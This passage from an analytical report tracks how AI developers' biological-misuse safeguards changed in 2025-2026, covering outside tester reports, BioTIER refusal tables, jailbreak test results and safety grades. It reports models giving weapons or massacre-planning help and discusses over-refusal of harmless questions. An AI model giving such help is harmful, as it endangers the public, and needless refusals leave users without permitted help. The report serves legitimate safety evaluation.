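Shah is right that the test was not comprehensive, and Timm and colleagues agree. But they intended it as a minimum standard, which makes the objection less reassuring. Even if the test doesn't cover all of a developer's safeguards, the developer still needs to fix any failures it reveals.

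Google's biology filter and Grok 4.5's stronger biology safeguards both came before the public ranking, so the ranking can't have prompted them, though earlier private conversations could have contributed.

Grok 4.7 is a better candidate for a response to outside testing. SpaceXAI released it with new safeguards less than eight weeks after the leaderboard, so the timing fits. But the base model was also new, and the company might have replaced the safeguards anyway.

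### Who lets testers in

The table compares cases in which outside testers told developers about a weakness.

| Developer | Tester | Access | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | FAR.AI | Before release | Weakness addressed before launch |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Before release | Refusals on the failed task rose from 2.1% to 100% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro (persuasion) | FAR.AI | Public model | Improved, then Gemini 3 Pro got worse |
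| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | Mindgard | No invitation reported | Review after the BBC's inquiry; next model still easy to jailbreak |
| Google and xAI, July 2026 | FAR.AI | Public models | Public reply from Google; effect on safeguards unclear |

Testers with early access have a practical advantage over critics who arrive after launch, who are asking the company to change a product that people already use. Before launch, a developer can fix a model without admitting a failure to its customers, and it may already have staff assigned to act on the test results.

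But the table makes access look more effective than it is. A company that invites testers in probably wants to find its faults and might have fixed many of them without help. Mindgard also reported to Moonshot privately at first, and Moonshot didn't answer. So the developer's attitude may matter more than whether a report is public or private.

Developers' failures to act on private reports are also less likely to become known. Adam Gleave didn't name the developer that had no plans to fix a severe jailbreak. xAI didn't publish what outside evaluators found in Grok 4.20, so the public can't tell whether it acted on the results. A fair count would have to include every fault testers reported and what the developer did about it.

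xAI offers a partial test within one company. SecureBio helped it with biology, which is where Grok later resisted misuse best. That help may well have made the difference, but other developers also started with biology, and xAI may have sought SecureBio's help because it had already decided to take biology seriously.

Even testers whom a developer invites may not get a satisfactory response from the developer. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (The Star, April 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that a chatbot told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test it before release, how to plan a massacre. Other scientists shared transcripts of similar conversations. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the developers replied that many tests had used older models, that newer ones would refuse some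 of the worst requests, and that the answers did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm. Those replies may be correct, but they don't identify a safeguard that changed because of the tests.

### Critics of the leading companies

OpenAI has not always acted on warnings from its own staff. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees kept finding problematic answers from GPT-5 after its release. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers, and OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating that autumn. The company may have had good technical reasons for the new rating, but it had apparently been less responsive to its own employees than to SecureBio, for whom it repaired GPT-6.2 Astra within days.

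Anthropic was also a target. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", which gained more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Hendrycks, a director of the center, was advising xAI when Anthropic's Marks criticized xAI, which could be a reason to discount the statement, as Barak expected people to discount his posts. But the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so a link to one competitor can't explain most of the support.

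The statement mainly criticized Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organizers also objected that the company had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Neither complaint was about how its models respond to weapons requests, which Anthropic had some of the best results of any developer in refusing. Anthropic was called unsafe despite its good misuse safeguards, which makes such safeguards less valuable to a company that hopes they will improve its reputation.

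## Whether lagging developers caught up in 2025 and 2026

Some lagging developers caught up, at least in biology. Google's models went from refusing about a tenth of hazardous questions to nearly three quarters, and Meta reported an even larger change. xAI was already fairly close to the leaders on direct questions, but refusal rates for two of its models dropped within weeks of SecureBio's first measurements. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba improved only modestly, if at all, and Mistral made no visible progress. Resistance to jailbreaks improved much less evenly.

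Results show a trend only if they come from the same test. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did badly on SecureBio's BioTIER, and the later Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nearly all of FAR.AI's direct weapons requests. But the two tests used different questions, so much of the apparent improvement may come from the change of test.

### From one generation to the next

BioTIER is the best record of change between model generations because Marshall and colleagues asked older and newer models from most of the developers the same questions. The percentages are the shares of hazardous questions that the models refused.

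| Developer | Earlier models | Refused | Later models | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.1% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 77.3% | Grok 4.20 | 80.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 series | 11% to 26% | GPT-5 series | 47% to 73% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 series | 9% to 12% | Gemini 3 series | 45% to 54% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B Thinking | under 30% | Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3.7 Max | 30% to 33% |
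| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 5.6% | V4 Pro | under 30% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | under 30% | Kimi K2.6 | under 30% |
| Mistral | Medium 3.1 | 9% to 10% | Medium 3.5 | 9% to 10% |

Google improved more than any other lagging developer in this table. Its Gemini 2.5 models were about 80 percentage points behind Claude Opus 4, their contemporary, while Gemini 3 Flash came within 40 points of Claude Opus 4.5. Google's rise then stalled, and the later Gemini 3.5 Flash refused fewer than half of the questions.

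OpenAI's rates also levelled off after a large jump, and GPT-5.4 refused no more than GPT-5 had.

Anthropic improved too, so the other developers had to improve more to catch up, but Anthropic had little room left to improve. A company that already refuses 95% of the questions can gain only five more percentage points. The gap in refusal rates will therefore tend to close even if every developer works equally hard, so a smaller gap is weak evidence that the lagging developers are trying harder than the leaders.

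SecureBio ran all of these tests in 2026, including those on models from 2025. If Google had strengthened Gemini 2.5's safeguards before it was tested, for instance, Google's real progress was larger than the table shows. This matters less for open-weight models, because developers can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek's progress is hard to judge because V3.1, which did worse than its predecessor in CAISI's tests, was probably a low point. V4 Pro's improvement may partly be a recovery from that decline. V4 Pro is also considerably more capable than V3.1, so a somewhat higher refusal rate doesn't mean that it is safer to release.

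Mistral is the clearest example of a developer that did not improve, since its newer Medium 3.5 was not meaningfully stricter than Medium 3.1.

### The same model a few weeks later

Some hosted models also changed noticeably after release. The table shows the share of hazardous questions each model refused. It combines the two rounds of testing by Marshall and colleagues with results from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which covers the regular tracking SecureBio began in October.

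| Model | May | July 2 | Early October | Early November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | | |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | | |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | about 99% | about 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | | | 88.5% | about 80% |

In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 49 points behind Claude Opus 4.8. By July it was about 22 points behind, and it had gone from refusing the least of the three non-Anthropic models to refusing the most. The improvement came from Google's new filter, so a lagging developer can evidently close much of the gap without releasing a new model, at least on direct questions.

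OpenAI and xAI fell further behind. GPT-5.5's gap with Claude grew from 28 points to 43, and Grok 4.20's grew from 15 to 27. Chance can't explain changes this large, since SecureBio asked each of 398 questions ten times in both rounds. The declines also covered many biological topics, which looks more like a general loosening of safeguards than the repair of one mistaken block. OpenAI may have loosened its safeguards deliberately, given its policy of discussing dual-use biology in general terms.

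Grok 4.7 repeated the pattern in the autumn. In early October it refused more hazardous questions than Grok 4.20 had in either round. A month later its score had fallen almost to Grok 4.20's May level, and SecureBio traced the drop to the filter blocking less often.

The comparison is more encouraging if made after each model's figure had fallen, to 68% for Grok 4.20 in July and about 80% for Grok 4.7 in November. This suggests that xAI kept some of its gain, but two months is too short to know where Grok 4.7's figure will settle.

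xAI got little in return that the test could detect. The drop of 8.5 points means that Grok 4.7 answered about 34 more of the hazardous questions. Its score on the 144 harmless questions stayed between 97% and 99%, a range of about three questions. Real traffic might justify the change better, because ordinary users ask vastly more harmless questions than dangerous ones, and even a tiny cut in mistaken blocks could help many of them.

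Anthropic loosened its safeguards while giving up far less protection. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on October 29 and 56.7% a week later, while its refusals of hazardous questions barely changed. Anthropic wrote in a system card that November that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' mistakes, which fits SecureBio's finding that the filter was blocking less.

Even after that improvement, Opus 5.5 refused more than two fifths of the harmless questions, many of which are close to the boundary with hazardous ones. Claude Opus 4.8 had answered over 86% of the harmless questions while refusing 95% of the hazardous ones. Between the two models, the refusal rate on hazardous questions rose by about four percentage points, and the answer rate on harmless questions fell by about 30. A lagging developer would do well to aim for Opus 4.8's balance, and the few points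 of extra protection in Opus 5.5 are a poor measure of how far behind that developer is.

Most of the other models in SecureBio's tracking held steady through October, so large shifts are not universal.

### Meta's 98%

Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B had done badly on BioTIER. On April 8, 2026, Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, and announced that the model had refused 98% of requests that could help someone develop a biological weapon (Fortune, 2026). Meta published the details three weeks later in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

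Meta got the 98% figure by running an earlier, 501-question version of BioTIER. It tested its Meta AI assistant with all safeguards active and compared it with five other models.

| System | Hazardous questions refused, Meta's run |
|---|---|
| Meta AI (Muse Spark) | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.3% |

Companies' tests of their own products deserve some suspicion, but Meta's can be partly checked against SecureBio's later measurements. SecureBio measured 94.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 73.3% for GPT-5.4, both within two points of Meta's results. Its May figure for Gemini, 45.5%, was well below Meta's, but Gemini's safeguards are known to have changed that summer and may have changed earlier too. Meta's grading was therefore probably not lenient, and the 98% is likely roughly right for direct questions.

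Meta AI was also stricter than Claude on a harder set of 63 text questions from SecureBio's virology test, which SecureBio had marked as ones a model should refuse. Meta AI refused 86.7% of them, compared with 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.6% for GPT-5.4.

The evidence on jailbreaks is less impressive. Meta ran the BioTIER questions with five fixed, well-known attacks, and its assistant refused between 92.6% and 99.2% of them. The attacks can't have been very demanding, because GPT-5.4 refused more questions with each of them than with no attack. In a broader test of forbidden requests, an attacker that adapted over several messages succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. That test wasn't specifically about weapons, and Meta left testing its chemical and biological safeguards against adaptive attacks to future work.

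Meta therefore seems to have caught up on direct questions but remained somewhat behind on jailbreaks. Part of the change came from how people get the model. They use Muse Spark through Meta's own assistant, where Meta can run filters, whereas anyone can download Llama 3.3. Meta also judged that Muse Spark without safeguards probably reached its "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons, and released it after adding safeguards. In July it made the same judgement about the next version, which it also released after adding safeguards (Meta, *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026).

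### Less progress against jailbreaks

xAI offers the cleanest comparison of two successive models under attack. Timm and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, and the newer model no longer had the older one's weakness in biology.

In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. It also had more in total when a program assembled the attacks at random. xAI had fixed a serious problem in biology, but Grok had become easier to break overall.

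Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and their successors withstood every attack in the same test, so outside biology xAI was no closer to the leaders in July than it had been with Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5's falling BioTIER score reflects a greater willingness to answer direct questions, but there is no sign that its defences against jailbreaks got weaker.

Google was behind OpenAI in FAR.AI's results in July, and still behind in Gray Swan's results for the newest models late in the year. The two sets of results don't show whether Google narrowed the gap in between, because one group counted universal jailbreaks and the other counted single breaks.

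### The 2026 safety grades

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and the grades in the two areas most relevant to catastrophic misuse. Scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

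| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
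| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. No other lagging developer's grade improved. DeepSeek and Z.ai had also failed in the Future of Life Institute's summer *AI Safety Index* (2025), so DeepSeek went from an F to a D and back to an F within a year. As of December 2, 2026, the institute still listed the July edition as its latest.

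These grades measure much more than protection against weapons. They also cover whistleblowing policies, military work, lobbying and plans for controlling superhuman AI. Z.ai and Alibaba both overtook xAI in these grades, although xAI's Grok 4.20 refused far more of BioTIER's hazardous questions than their models did.

xAI's fall has several causes that have little to do with biology. Reviewers criticized it over sexualized images of children made with Grok. The institute had just added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the area in which xAI received an F. For the first time, xAI also didn't answer the institute's survey. A more relevant criticism was that xAI had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to decisions about release, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

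The reviewers saw evidence only up to June 3, so they could not consider xAI's revised safety framework or the long Grok 4.5 system card, both published within the next six weeks. They did have Meta's report on Muse Spark but still judged Meta's safety framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks, which shows how far a company's written policy can differ from its product's refusals.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, because businesses that use their models can add their own controls (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That is a fair objection about safeguards that run outside the model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework, which a company can write however it releases its models. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several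 reviewers share its concerns. Their views may make the grades harsh overall, but they explain less about why Meta rose while xAI fell.

The low grades of Chinese companies may partly reflect how the index is scored. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that its index rewards voluntary self-governance, which is less common in China, where companies rely more on government regulation. But DeepSeek's models also did badly when testers simply asked them dangerous questions, so the evidence of its weak protection doesn't depend on the index.

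### Weaker promises from the leaders

The gap can also narrow because leading developers weaken their own commitments. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced its pledge with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

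In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if the other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and neither they nor any other company offered to slow or pause first.

Conditions of this kind give lagging developers an influence they didn't have before. A unilateral pledge requires a company to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready, whatever its rivals do, but a conditional pledge may let the company relax that rule if a rival releases a similar model with poor safeguards.

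Tests so far show no decline in Anthropic's protection against biological misuse since it weakened its pause pledge. Claude refused about 95% of SecureBio's hazardous questions in July and about 99% in November. But a pause pledge matters most when a company has a dangerous model ready to sell before its safeguards are finished, and the refusal rates of released models can't show what Anthropic would do in that situation.
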